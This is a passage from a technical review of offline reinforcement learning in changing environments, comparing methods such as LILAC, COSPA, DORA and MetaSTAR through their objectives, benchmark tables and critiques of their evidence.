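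In its basic form, the assumption of a fixed rule also requires a policy's present performance to contain all the information relevant to its future performance. In the load example, a constant push of 1.255 misses the target speed by the same amount at a mass of 1.20 as at a mass of about 1.32. If the load is getting heavier, though, performance is about to improve at the lower mass and decline at the higher one. Conditioning on several past episodes, as OPEN does in the experiments, can distinguish the two cases. No amount of history helps if the rule itself changes, for example because someone replaces the motors.

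Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, rely on patterns that recur instead of a trend. Music listeners, for example, want different songs at weekends and in different seasons. To predict a policy's value at a future time $t'$, their estimator uses logged decisions that share a chosen time feature $\phi$ with it, such as the day of the week:

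$$\frac1n\sum_i\left[\frac{\mathbb 1[\phi(t_i)=\phi(t')]}{p(\phi(t'))}\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i,t')}{\pi_\beta(a_i\mid x_i,t_i)}\,\big(r_i-\hat f(x_i,t_i,a_i)\big)+\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,\hat f(x_i,t',a)\right]$$

The fraction with $\phi$ selects the matching data and scales it up. For a forecast about a Saturday, with data spread evenly over the week, it discards six sevenths of the log and multiplies the rest by seven. The next fraction is the usual importance weight, with $x_i$ describing the user. The function $\hat f$ is a fitted prediction of the reward, meant to account for differences between past Saturdays and the coming one.

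The bias is zero if $\hat f$ correctly predicts how the expected reward changes between the matching past times and $t'$, even if its predictions are off by a constant. Finer time features make the matching data more similar to the future but leave less of it, so they reduce bias and increase variance, as a shorter window does. Shimizu and colleagues also adapted the estimator to learn a policy for a future date. Both the estimator and the learning method did better than existing methods on synthetic data and real recommendation data.

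The setting is a contextual bandit, in which today's recommendation has no effect on tomorrow's situation, so it excludes active change and multi-step control. Recurring time features also help little with wear. If a bearing is more worn this December than ever before, no data from an earlier December matches its condition, and the forecast depends on how well $\hat f$ extrapolates.

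## How can an agent predict the next episode's parameters from past episodes?

A forecast of a policy's value helps an operator decide whether to deploy it, but does not change the policy. To act well in changed conditions, the agent needs an estimate of the hidden parameter before its first action. In the load example, dividing the push by the speed gave the mass, and a line through the past masses predicted the next one. No such formula exists for a walking robot with a dozen motors, so the agent has to learn from the recorded episodes how to infer the hidden parameter from an episode and how the parameter changes from one episode to the next.

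### LILAC: reconstruct each episode, then predict the next

LILAC (Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic), the online method that Xie and colleagues built for dynamic-parameter MDPs, learns both together. An inference network reads a finished episode $\tau^i$ and outputs a distribution $q(z^i\mid\tau^i)$ over a latent, a short vector that stands for the hidden parameter. A decoder receives the latent with a state and action from the episode and tries to reproduce the next state and the reward. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its earlier inputs, predicts each latent from the ones before it. Training maximises

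$$\sum_i\Big[\sum_t \log p(s_{t+1},r_t\mid s_t,a_t,z^i)\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z^i\mid\tau^i)\,\|\,p(z^i\mid z^{i-1})\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It penalises differences between the latent inferred from the episode and the latent predicted beforehand, which pushes the latents towards a predictable sequence. The policy and the Q-function take the latent as an extra input. A new episode starts with no data from which to infer the latent, so the policy uses the predicted latent throughout the episode.

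Xie and colleagues tested LILAC on a simulated arm reaching for an unseen moving target, a running robot with a changing target speed and wind, and a four-legged robot with a changing payload. LILAC got higher and steadier returns than SAC, which learned behaviour averaged over all the conditions. In one test, the target moved 0.2 to 0.8 radians along a circle per episode, and the size of the shift made little difference. Once a policy has learned to act at every target position, it only needs the right latent, however far the target has moved since the last episode.

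All of these quantities followed sine waves or circles. The payload, for example, completed a cycle about every 21 episodes, so the agent could practise on each mass many times. A load that only gets heavier would be a harder test.

The decoder gives the latent little training signal when the dynamics vary slightly and the state has many dimensions. Suppose a robot's state consists of 30 numbers, and the decoder predicts each with an average squared error of 1 because contact with the ground is hard to model. A heavier load shifts two of the numbers by 0.1. A latent that captured the load perfectly would lower the total squared error from 30.02 to 30.00, less than a tenth of one percent. Almost any improvement in modelling the ordinary motion of the legs would reduce the error more, so training is unlikely to encode the load in the latent. A moving target is much easier to encode because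 it changes the reward directly. When Ackermann and colleagues built offline variants of LILAC, they found that reconstruction was feasible when the reward varied or the problem was small, but difficult for robots whose dynamics changed a little.

### Working out the parameter during the episode

An agent can also infer the hidden parameter while it acts, without forecasting it. It starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible values, and updates it after every step. VariBAD (Zintgraf et al., 2020) approximates this belief with a recurrent encoder that outputs the mean and variance of a latent variable at each step. As in LILAC, the encoder trains alongside a decoder that reconstructs states and rewards.

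The policy takes the variance as an input, so it can learn to explore when uncertainty is high. In one task from *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020), the goal lies somewhere on a semi-circle, and the reward is zero except near the goal. The trained agent sweeps along the semi-circle in the first episode until it finds the goal, then goes straight there in the second.

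Dorfman and colleagues adapted VariBAD, which learns online, to fixed datasets and called the result BOReL. They found that offline data can make the environments impossible to tell apart. Suppose one agent in the record learned to reach a goal at the left end of the semi-circle, another learned to reach a goal at the right end, and neither visited the other's end. The data fit a single environment with two goals as well as they fit two environments with one goal each. An agent trained on such data believed the goal was at the first point it reached on the semi-circle.

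BOReL has two remedies. Policy replaying returns to each training environment and runs the policies trained in the others, so that every environment has data from the same mixture of policies. Reward relabelling applies when environments differ only in their rewards. It copies a trajectory from one environment to another and recalculates the rewards with the second environment's reward function, which the learner has to know. Without these remedies, BOReL did poorly in the four tasks where only a few places reveal which environment the agent is in and the recorded agents visited different places. The remedies had little effect in the other three tasks, where nearly every step is informative. For example, wind pushes the agent throughout the episode in one of them.

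The variety of the data also mattered more than the choice of offline algorithm. On a version of the semi-circle task with a four-legged robot, the average return was 172 when the recorded episodes started from widely spread positions and 99 when they all started from the same point. Using CQL to train the Q-function raised these averages only to 176 and 112.

*ContraBAR* (Choshen and Tamar, 2023) replaces VariBAD's decoder with a classifier. Given the latent and the actions that follow, the classifier has to distinguish the state and reward that actually occurred $k$ steps later in the same episode from false candidates taken from other episodes. The network therefore doesn't have to reproduce every detail of the future.

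The current state, the actions and ordinary dynamics are often enough to pick the right candidate, so the latent needn't contain the hidden parameter. For example, a robot standing by the left-hand wall will still be near that wall five steps later, while most of the false candidates are elsewhere in the room. Choshen and Tamar describe a remedy called hard negative mining, which uses false candidates that only the hidden parameter can rule out, such as the true future state paired with a reward from a different task. When the dynamics vary, creating such candidates requires a simulator. A simpler remedy is to remove the part of the network that reads the future actions, which makes the future state harder to predict from ordinary dynamics. They found that this worked well in practice, including when the dynamics varied.

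### COSPA: telling whole episodes apart

COSPA (Contrastive Predictive Non-Stationarity Adaptation), which Ackermann and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the classifier to whole episodes. Its dataset contains many deployments of 10 to 20 consecutive episodes each. All the deployments follow the same dynamic-parameter MDP, like identical robots that wear out in the same way but have reached different stages. The behaviour policy sees only the state, so it acts the same way whatever the hidden parameter is.

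An encoder takes a transition $(s,a,r,s')$ sampled from an episode and outputs a latent $\tilde z$ of two to eight numbers. A recurrent network condenses the latents of the episodes up to episode $i$ into a vector $c_i$. A classifier $f$ then scores how well a candidate episode fits as the one that came $k$ episodes later in the same deployment. One candidate, $\tau^+$, is genuine, and the others, $\tau^-_1,\dots,\tau^-_N$, come from other deployments. The three networks train together on the InfoNCE loss:

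$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp f(\tau^+,c_i)}{\exp f(\tau^+,c_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp f(\tau^-_j,c_i)}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability the classifier assigns to the genuine episode. With four false candidates and equal scores, the probability is 1/5 and the loss is 1.61. If the genuine episode scores 3 points higher than the others, the probability rises to 0.83 and the loss falls to 0.18. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, because some false candidates have the same hidden parameter as the genuine episode. With five equally common parameter values and four false candidates, it would be right about 67% of the time.

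*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced this loss and showed that, at the optimum, the classifier's $\exp f$ is proportional to $p(\tau\mid c)/p(\tau)$, which is how much more likely an episode is given the history than in general. For example, if a robot's load has grown in each of the last three episodes, an episode with an even heavier load gets a high ratio.

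The 2018 paper also showed that minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between history and future, which is a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Ackermann and colleagues use this result to justify the loss. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) weakened that justification in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* by showing that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version estimated mutual information accurately but did not produce more useful representations, and they conclude that the benefit comes from learning the ratios. COSPA needs only the ratios, so it does not depend on the mutual information justification.

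Comparing whole episodes prevents ContraBAR's shortcut because ordinary dynamics don't connect one episode to another. Each episode begins from a fresh starting state, so the robot's position at the end of one doesn't help the classifier recognise a later one. The same policy produced the genuine and false candidates under the same basic physics, so the hidden parameter is the only systematic difference between them. The classifier can therefore beat chance only if the latents carry information about that parameter. This holds only if the deployments are alike in every other respect. If each robot had a different camera angle or operator, the classifier could use that to recognise the robot instead.

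Once the encoder is trained, COSPA averages its output over all the transitions in each episode of the dataset and attaches the average to every state in that episode, so that $s$ becomes $(s,\tilde z)$. The history vector $c_i$ could also have been used as the estimate, but it predicts $k$ episodes ahead, so the first $k$ episodes of each deployment would have had no label.

A separate recurrent network then learns to predict each episode's latent from the latents of the consecutive episodes before it in the dataset, minimising the squared error. During deployment, COSPA encodes the recent episodes, predicts the next episode's latent and gives that prediction to the policy for the whole episode.

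TD3+BC trains the policy on the enlarged state, which includes the latent. In the load example, adding the latent solves part of the problem, because a Q-function that does not take the mass as an input cannot tell the right push from the wrong one. But the cloning term still pulls the policy towards logged actions that were chosen without considering the hidden parameter. Ackermann and colleagues therefore weakened this term by raising the weight on the Q-value from 2.5 to 6.5 in every task except the simplest. They decided against IQL because it keeps the policy too close to the logged actions.

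### Returns on six tasks

In the three small tasks, the agent is a point that moves in steps of limited size. In 1D-Goal, it moves along a line, and the goal alternates between two positions. In 2D-Goal, the goal moves back and forth between five positions on a circle. In 2D-Wind, the goal is fixed, but a wind almost as strong as the agent's largest step changes direction between episodes.

The other three tasks use simulated four-legged robots. In Ant-Weight, the torso's mass ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 times normal. In Ant-Leg, the length of every leg segment ranges from 0.75 to 1.25 times normal. Ackermann and colleagues removed the torso's height from the Ant-Leg observations because it would have revealed the leg length at the first step. Barkour-Weight uses a realistic simulation of an existing robot, Barkour, with a body mass from 1 to 4 times normal.

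The blind policy in the table receives only the current observation, while the oracle also receives the true hidden parameter. VRNN is the offline method related to LILAC, and it has a decoder. The minus signs after BOReL and ContraBAR mark versions without some of their original techniques. All the methods use TD3+BC for the policy. The figures are mean returns at the end of training, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 training runs, and higher is better.

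| Task | Oracle | COSPA | VRNN | ContraBAR− | BOReL− | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D-Goal | −20.79 ± 2.40 | −18.59 ± 1.83 | −21.86 ± 3.96 | −42.43 ± 3.85 | −36.41 ± 4.32 | −50.95 ± 0.02 |
| 2D-Goal | −31.48 ± 1.46 | −36.39 ± 2.72 | −56.20 ± 3.47 | −68.77 ± 6.63 | −52.09 ± 1.18 | −52.34 ± 0.10 |
| 2D-Wind | 22.81 ± 2.01 | 23.63 ± 2.38 | 13.03 ± 2.75 | 12.04 ± 4.45 | 10.63 ± 2.17 | 18.88 ± 2.03 |
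| Ant-Weight | 2750 ± 98 | 3104 ± 100 | 3035 ± 211 | 2715 ± 79 | 2637 ± 188 | 2797 ± 87 |
| Ant-Leg | 1407 ± 92 | 1493 ± 97 | 1231 ± 98 | 1201 ± 92 | 862 ± 121 | 1273 ± 142 |
| Barkour-Weight | 18.71 ± 0.05 | 18.13 ± 0.14 | 15.34 ± 0.46 | 14.90 ± 1.38 | 17.22 ± 0.50 | 17.19 ± 0.40 |

COSPA has a higher mean than the blind policy on every task. The advantage is large on the two goal tasks, where a policy that doesn't know the goal can do little better than wait somewhere in the middle. It is smaller on the robots, between 5% and 17%. The intervals overlap only on Ant-Leg, but the difference there, 220, is more than twice its standard error. COSPA's latent helped even on Barkour-Weight, where the observation includes the last few readings and actions, from which a blind policy could in principle work out the weight.

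On Ant-Weight, the oracle unexpectedly did no better than the blind policy, while COSPA and VRNN beat both. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a learned latent may represent the similarity between different weights better than a single number does. Because the oracle is not an upper limit on this task, the share of the oracle gap that a method closes is a poor measure of its performance.

The comparison with VRNN is the best evidence for replacing the decoder. VRNN's forecasts of the next latent were inaccurate, so during testing Ackermann and colleagues gave its policy a latent from a recorded episode with the correct hidden parameter. Even with this help, which COSPA didn't have, VRNN scored below the blind policy on four of the six tasks. The researchers also searched more widely for good settings for the baselines than for COSPA, except on Barkour-Weight, where a full search would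 have taken too much compute.

These tests are easier than real wear because the hidden parameter cycles through two or five fixed values, which are the same in training and testing. In Ant-Leg, the legs grow longer over five episodes and then return to their shortest length. COSPA's predictor therefore has to recognise its place in a cycle it saw in training. In the load example, it would have to produce a latent for a mass outside the training range, and the policy would have to act correctly on a latent it had never received. None of the six tasks tests either ability. All 20 runs on a task used the same dataset, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary with new data.

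### Why BOReL and ContraBAR did badly

Ackermann and colleagues left out policy replaying, reward relabelling and hard negative mining because their setting rules them out. The log comes from a single policy that doesn't depend on the hidden parameter, so there are no specialised policies to replay. Reward relabelling needs the reward function for every value of the hidden parameter, and hard negative mining needs either that or a simulator, but a learner with only a log has neither. They give these omissions as one reason for the poor results. Another is that both methods were designed for data from specialised policies and tested mostly on tasks with changing rewards.

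The missing techniques probably explain less than this suggests. Policy replaying gives every environment data from the same policies, but here a single policy had already gathered all the data. Reward relabelling is irrelevant to the four tasks in which the dynamics change. Dorfman and colleagues found that policy replaying made little difference on their own wind task, which 2D-Wind closely follows. Yet BOReL− scored 10.63 on 2D-Wind, far below the blind policy's 18.88. In the tasks with changing dynamics, Ackermann and colleagues kept ContraBAR's network that reads future actions, which they understood to be the recommendation. Choshen and Tamar had found that ContraBAR also worked without this network in such tasks, and removing it might have removed the shortcut without a simulator.

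Other handicaps may have mattered more. To keep training efficient, Ackermann and colleagues let BOReL− and ContraBAR− infer the hidden parameter only from the first 10 steps of each episode on Ant-Leg and Barkour-Weight, and the first 50 on Ant-Weight, then froze the latent for the rest of the episode. The amount of data could also have mattered. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (2021) notes that BOReL originally used 400 million transitions on a running task. That paper's own dataset had 240,000 transitions of lower quality, and it gives this difference as the likely reason BOReL did worse there. COSPA clearly beat these reduced versions, but the experiments can't show how it would compare with the full methods in a setting that allows them.

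### When the latent is wrong or the future is unpredictable

On 2D-Goal, BOReL−'s return was no better than the blind policy's, even though a simple linear classifier could recover the true goal from its latents with fairly high accuracy. To investigate, Ackermann and colleagues gave a policy the true hidden parameter with a fixed probability and a random wrong one otherwise. Even when the parameter was correct 84% of the time, the return could be significantly worse than with perfect information.

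The geometry of the task partly explains why a highly accurate latent doesn't guarantee a good return. A wrong goal on the circle is about 1.5 units from the right one on average, while the centre is 1 unit from every goal. An agent that always acts on its latent and is right 84% of the time ends up 0.24 units from the goal on average. It therefore loses about a quarter of the advantage that a perfect latent would give it over an agent that ignores the latent and stays at the centre. With accuracy below about 34%, it would do better to stay at the centre. Ackermann and colleagues also point to earlier findings that offline reinforcement learning is sensitive to noise in the state, and the latent is part of the state the policy receives.

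A second test varied how predictable the hidden parameter was. In 1D-Goal the goal normally switches sides after every episode. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the next goal with a random choice between the two positions with probability $\sigma$. The best possible forecast is then right with probability $1-\sigma/2$, which falls from 1 at $\sigma=0$ to 1/2 at $\sigma=1$. COSPA did better than BOReL− when the goal was predictable and worse when it was close to random. An agent that infers the goal during the episode loses some time at the start, however regular the changes are, while an agent that can't revise its forecast loses the whole episode when the forecast is wrong.

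The two approaches can be combined, as they were in the load example. Xie and colleagues proposed that LILAC start from the predicted latent and update it during the episode. COSPA could do the same in principle, because its encoder works on single transitions and doesn't need a finished episode.

Later work has tried forecasting on less regular series: Ada and colleagues applied it in 2025 to sensor errors taken from real data.

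### Where the context comes from

When Ackermann and colleagues tested COSPA, they used the behaviour policy to run the earlier episodes that served as context. They then ran the learned policy in the next episode and scored only that episode. In a real deployment, the learned policy would normally run every episode, so the context would come from its own past episodes. The encoder was never trained on data from that policy, which acts differently from the behaviour policy by design.

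An encoder trained on the old controller's data may still work with the learned policy if it has learned how the hidden parameter changes the result of an action, because that relationship is the same whoever acts. But training doesn't guarantee that it learns this. Suppose the old controller lets a robot sag under heavy loads, and the encoder learns to infer a heavy load from the sagging. The learned policy stiffens the legs to compensate, and the better it does this, the less sagging there is for the encoder to detect. The encoder then estimates a light load, the predictor forecasts another light load, and the policy stops compensating in the next episode. The robot sags again, the encoder detects the heavy load, and the cycle repeats.

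An operator could avoid the problem by sometimes running the old controller to provide fresh context, but if each forecast needs four episodes from the old controller, the learned policy runs only one episode in five. The operator could also log some episodes with the learned policy and retrain the encoder on them, but then the method is no longer purely offline. LILAC avoids the problem because it keeps training on its own episodes.

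The arrangement also favours COSPA over the methods that infer the hidden parameter during the episode. BOReL− and ContraBAR− inferred it from the steps of their own learned policies, so the change of policy affected them but not COSPA. A fairer test would run each learned policy for a whole deployment, using its own past episodes as context.

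## How does an agent tell a change in the environment from a change in behaviour?

COSPA's training data all came from a single policy that ignored the robot's load, but real logs rarely do. A skilled operator pushes a heavy load harder than a light one, so the pushes alone show which load it was. A context encoder can then learn to identify the load from the operator's habits instead of from the physics, and it will fail once a learned policy that acts differently takes over.

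Most research on this problem comes from offline meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related environments so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent learns from one fixed dataset per environment, each usually produced by a different behaviour policy. The environments come in no particular order and usually stay fixed during a test, so the setting is a hidden-parameter MDP without drift. However, an agent that tracks drift needs the same kind of encoder and has the same bias.

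### Two sites with different operators

Suppose the load example has two sites, each with its own operator. Every logged push is 1 at site A and 2 at site B, and every logged speed is 1. The load may have a mass of 1 at site A and 2 at site B. Alternatively, the sites may be identical, with a governor that holds the speed at 1 for any push between 1 and 2, and the operators may only differ in their habits.

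| Site | Logged push | Logged speed | Speed with the other site's push, if the masses differ | Speed with the other site's push, if there is a governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both explanations fit the whole log. A million more steps from the same operators would not show which is right, but a single push of 1 at site B would. The semi-circle data of Dorfman and colleagues have the same ambiguity, and their policy replaying resolves it by supplying the missing actions.

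An encoder may rely on behaviour even when the data are enough to reveal a difference in the environment. Suppose the masses differ and each operator uses the other's push one time in a hundred. These rare pushes are enough to show that the masses differ. But an encoder that looks only at the size of the push still identifies the site correctly 99% of the time from one step, and almost always from several, so training does little to make it learn anything else.

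The shortcut fails in deployment. If the learned policy starts at site B with a push of 1, the speed is 0.5. An encoder that had learned the physics would divide the push by the speed and get a mass of 2, but one that had learned the operators' habits maps the small push to the latent for the light load. The policy then pushes with 1 again, and the load keeps moving at half speed.

### FOCAL and CORRO

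*FOCAL* (2020) trains its encoder on the distances between latents. For two contexts, from environments $i$ and $j$, the loss is

$$\mathbb 1[i=j]\,\lVert z^i-z^j\rVert^2+\mathbb 1[i\neq j]\,\frac{\beta}{\lVert z^i-z^j\rVert^2+\epsilon_0}$$

Training pulls latents from the same environment together and pushes latents from different environments apart. With $\beta=1$ and a negligible $\epsilon_0$, two environments whose latents are 0.1 apart incur a penalty of 100, which falls to 1 at a distance of 1. This steep penalty keeps the latents of several environments from collapsing into one cluster. The encoder is trained separately from the Q-function, so errors in the Q-values can't distort it.

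However, any feature that separates the datasets will lower this loss, whether or not it relates to dynamics. In the two-site log, the easiest such feature is the size of the push.

*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) introduced CORRO, which trains an encoder to distinguish transitions without relying on the action. The encoder turns each transition into a latent, and a second network combines these into one latent for the whole context. A contrastive loss compares real transitions with false ones that have the same state and action but a generated outcome. For example, a push of 2 might produce a speed of 1 in the real transition and 2 in the false one, so only the physics distinguishes them. When the dynamics vary, a generative network trained on the pooled data supplies the false transition's next state. When only the reward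 varies, CORRO can randomise the reward instead.

However, the generator can only reproduce outcomes that are in the data. If nobody pushed with 2 at site A, the data contain only one outcome for that push, a speed of 1, so the false transition will be the same as the real one. CORRO can therefore discourage the shortcut when the behaviour policies overlap, but the ambiguity remains if they don't.

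### How DORA limits the influence of the behaviour policy

During training, CORRO's context is a run of 200 transitions, which is too slow for an environment that changes every 50 steps. DORA (Debiased Offline Representation for fast online Adaptation) uses only the last eight steps. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Offline Representation Learning for Fast Online Adaptation in Non-stationary Dynamics*, derived it from the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping the useful information in a signal and discarding the rest. The objective is

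$$\max\; I(Z;M)-\beta\,I(Z;A)$$

where $Z$ is the latent, $M$ the environment, $A$ the behaviour policy's actions and $I$ mutual information. The latent should reveal as much as possible about the environment and as little as possible about how the operator acts. Neither quantity is practical to compute, so training uses a bound on each.

For the first term, DORA keeps a running average $\bar z_i$ of the latents from each training environment and minimises

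$$L_{\text{Dist}}=-\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(-\lVert z_i-\bar z_i\rVert^2/\alpha)}{\sum_j\exp(-\lVert z_i-\bar z_j\rVert^2/\alpha)}$$

This loss has the same form as COSPA's InfoNCE loss, with the environments' average latents as the candidates. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Like FOCAL's loss, the loss rewards any difference between datasets, including one in behaviour.

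The second loss is meant to remove the behaviour. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over latents, and DORA penalises the change in that distribution when one more step arrives:

$$L_{\text{Debias}}=\sum_{i,t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid\tau^i_{0:t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\tau^i_{0:t-1})\big)$$

Here $\tau^i_{0:t}$ is the excerpt from environment $i$ up to step $t$. Each new step adds an action and the state that follows it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the action carries information about the behaviour policy, while the next state depends only on the environment once the action is given. They conclude that limiting the change limits the policy's influence.

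The argument has a gap, because the next state also contains the evidence about the dynamics. The penalty discourages changes to the latent whether a new step reveals an operator's habit or a heavier load. The penalty is also almost zero for a guess at the operator that is made from the first action and never revised. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased latent, and the support for DORA comes from experiments.

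In one of these, Zhang and colleagues cloned the behaviour of policies from different training environments and ran the clones in environments that the encoder had never seen. In the two sets of plots they show, each with two policies and five environments, the latents clustered by environment, not by policy. This is the right kind of test because the behaviour changes while the physics stays fixed. They show no matching plots for the other methods, so the test doesn't establish that those encoders would have failed. Removing the debias loss lowered returns on all three tasks where they tried it. Setting $\beta$ to 10 also hurt performance. They used 0.2 on some tasks and 1 on others, but an operator with only a log would have no returns to guide that choice.

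DORA first trains the encoder, a recurrent network that reads the last eight states and actions and outputs a latent of two numbers. It then attaches a latent to every logged transition and trains the policy and Q-function with CQL. In deployment, the encoder updates the latent at every step. The history starts as zeros, so the agent needs no separate period for gathering context.

### DORA's results

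The six tasks use four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Gravity varies in four tasks, one each for the half-cheetah, the inverted double pendulum, the two-legged walker and the one-legged hopper. In the other two, the half-cheetah's joint damping or torso mass varies instead. Each task has ten training environments, in which the varied parameter is between 0.54 and 1.84 times its normal value.

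Zhang and colleagues trained a separate SAC agent in each training environment and took the data from its replay buffer, the store of transitions the agent learned from. This gave 200,000 transitions per environment, or 40,000 for the pendulum. The behaviour policies therefore differed between environments by design, unlike in COSPA's tests.

In the table, the number before each arrow is the score in new, fixed environments whose parameters are within the training range. The number after it is the score when the parameter jumps to a new value every 50 steps. A score of 0 is the lowest return in the dataset and 100 is the highest. Offline ESCP is Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of an online method for sudden changes.

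| Task | DORA | Offline ESCP | CORRO | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, gravity | 86.3 → 71.6 | 78.2 → 65.4 | 56.7 → 54.1 | 52.0 → 50.0 |
| Pendulum, gravity | 100.1 → 97.1 | 96.6 → 85.9 | 76.8 → 69.7 | 75.0 → 8.7 |
| Walker, gravity | 66.9 → 40.5 | 52.8 → 27.3 | 44.5 → 33.6 | 17.2 → 17.9 |
| Hopper, gravity | 74.7 → 49.7 | 78.7 → 54.3 | 76.7 → 53.3 | 34.1 → 21.1 |
| Cheetah, damping | 97.9 → 91.8 | 93.9 → 80.7 | 53.8 → 52.4 | 39.4 → 37.3 |
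| Cheetah, torso mass | 61.6 → 60.1 | 56.2 → 54.0 | 51.9 → 45.6 | 39.4 → 42.2 |

DORA has the highest mean score on every task except Hopper, where offline ESCP and CORRO did better in both tests. Its lead over FOCAL is large, but its lead over offline ESCP is less certain because the scores come from five training runs and vary widely between them. In the changing test, these leads and DORA's deficit on Hopper are all smaller than two standard errors.

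CORRO and FOCAL were also at a disadvantage because every method had to work from eight steps that its own policy produced. When Zhang and colleagues let the methods gather context before the evaluation, DORA still did best on five of the six tasks, so the missing context can't fully explain its lead.

The fall from the first score to the second could come from the parameter changing during the episode or from its wider range, which runs from 0.48 to 2.07 times normal. One sixth of this range, measured on the logarithmic scale from which the values are drawn, lies outside the training range. On Hopper, DORA's score fell by only 4.2% when every value was outside the training range but stayed fixed, and by a third in the changing test, so the jumps probably caused most of the fall. The falls were also largest on Walker and Hopper, two robots that can topple if gravity changes in mid-stride.

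### Can states and actions reveal a new goal?

The reward function was the same in all of DORA's environments, and its encoder never sees a reward. To see what would happen if the goal moved instead, consider the probability of a sequence of states and actions:

$$p(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

If only the reward differs between environments, $T$ and the starting states are the same in all of them, so the sequence can reveal the goal only through the policy $\pi$. It does so in the training data because each behaviour policy heads for its own goal. The debias loss is meant to remove this information.

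After deployment, the agent loses even this clue. The learned policy chooses actions from the state and the latent, and neither contains any information about the new goal. If the latent stands for a goal on the left, the robot walks left, and an encoder trained on purposeful behaviour infers that the goal is on the left. The agent therefore can't identify the new goal unless something in the state depends on it, such as a camera image that shows it.

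The remedy is to include rewards in the context, as FOCAL, CORRO and the two 2026 methods below all do. But the agent then has to receive rewards during deployment. A robot can measure its own speed, but it may have no sensor for whether its owner is satisfied. If the reward is zero except near the goal, the agent also has to find the goal before it can learn much from the rewards.

### MetaSTAR: learning the latent with a world model

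A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, given the past and an action. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, use one to make the latent depend less on who gathered the data. Their method, MetaSTAR, builds on a way of dividing up the context that Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a method called UNICORN. The behaviour part, $X_b=(s,a)$, is what the policy did and where. The environment part, $X_t=(r,s')$, is how the environment responded. The information that the latent carries about the environment, $I(Z;M)$, then satisfies

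$$0\;\le\; I(Z;M)-I(Z;X_t\mid X_b)\;\le\; I(Z;X_b)$$

The subtracted term measures how much information the latent carries about responses to known actions, and an encoder should maximise it. The term on the right, $I(Z;X_b)$, includes information about the operator's habits. In the log of the two sites, a latent that identifies the site from the push has $I(Z;X_b)$ equal to one bit. The subtracted term is zero because every response is a speed of 1, and no training method can increase it with that log.

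MetaSTAR encodes each state, together with the previous reward, as a random vector. A Transformer, the type of network used in language models, reads the sequence of these vectors and actions and predicts the next vector. An extra input at the end collects information from the whole sequence, and a small network turns it into the latent. FOCAL's distance loss separates the latents of different environments.

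The policy learns from real transitions and from short continuations that the world model generates after reading eight real steps. A CQL-style penalty lowers the Q-values of generated actions that the data don't support.

Qian and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. If the world model's prediction loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the latents that any two behaviour policies produce in the same environment differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. The guarantee is weak in practice. It assumes that good predictions also bring the latent close to one fixed distribution for each environment, which is already most of the conclusion. Training also stops reducing the prediction loss once it reaches 1, where the bound is 1.41 and therefore uninformative, because total variation can never exceed 1. In the published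 loss functions, the latent appears only in FOCAL's term, so the world model affects the latent only through the Transformer they share. This indirect influence does seem to help, because removing the world-model loss lowered returns on most tasks.

The experiments measure the effect of the behaviour policy directly by testing each method twice, once with context from logged data and once with context that the agent gathers itself. The table gives the mean returns over three training runs, with the logged-data result first.

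| Task | What varies | FOCAL | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir | Target direction | 194 → 115 | 210 → 140 | 236 → 230 |
| Cheetah-Vel | Target speed | −36 → −57 | −32 → −56 | −33 → −60 |
| Cheetah-Vel-Sparse | Target speed | 242 → 196 | 238 → 212 | 296 → 260 |
| Point-Robot-Sparse | Goal position | 28 → 5 | 40 → 6 | 42 → 21 |
| Hopper-Param | Mass and friction | 253 → 245 | 296 → 289 | 276 → 279 |
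| Walker-Param | Mass and friction | 116 → 84 | 103 → 117 | 140 → 139 |

FOCAL loses 41% of its return on Ant-Dir when it has to gather its own context, while MetaSTAR loses less than 3%. On Cheetah-Vel, however, MetaSTAR loses slightly more than the others. The bias looks more harmful when the goal varies than when the physics does, since FOCAL and UNICORN lose almost nothing on Hopper-Param, and UNICORN does better there than MetaSTAR. MetaSTAR's advantage may therefore be smaller for a machine whose friction or load drifts than it is on Ant-Dir.

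Qian and colleagues removed the previous reward from MetaSTAR's input on three tasks with varying goals, and performance fell on all three. On Point-Robot-Sparse, it fell slightly with logged context but substantially when the agent gathered its own. Without the reward, the agent can still infer something about the goal from logged behaviour, as the formula above implies, but not from its own.

MetaSTAR also begins each new environment with a stretch of random actions, so an operator's habits can't mislead the encoder during that stretch. Few operators would accept random actions from a machine in service, though. Every test environment stays fixed, so the results don't show how soon the latent would respond to drift. The tests beyond the training range varied only the goals, not masses or friction. In those tests, MetaSTAR's return on Ant-Dir fell from 269 to 59, which was still the best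 of the five methods.

### Temporal consistency: predicting several steps ahead

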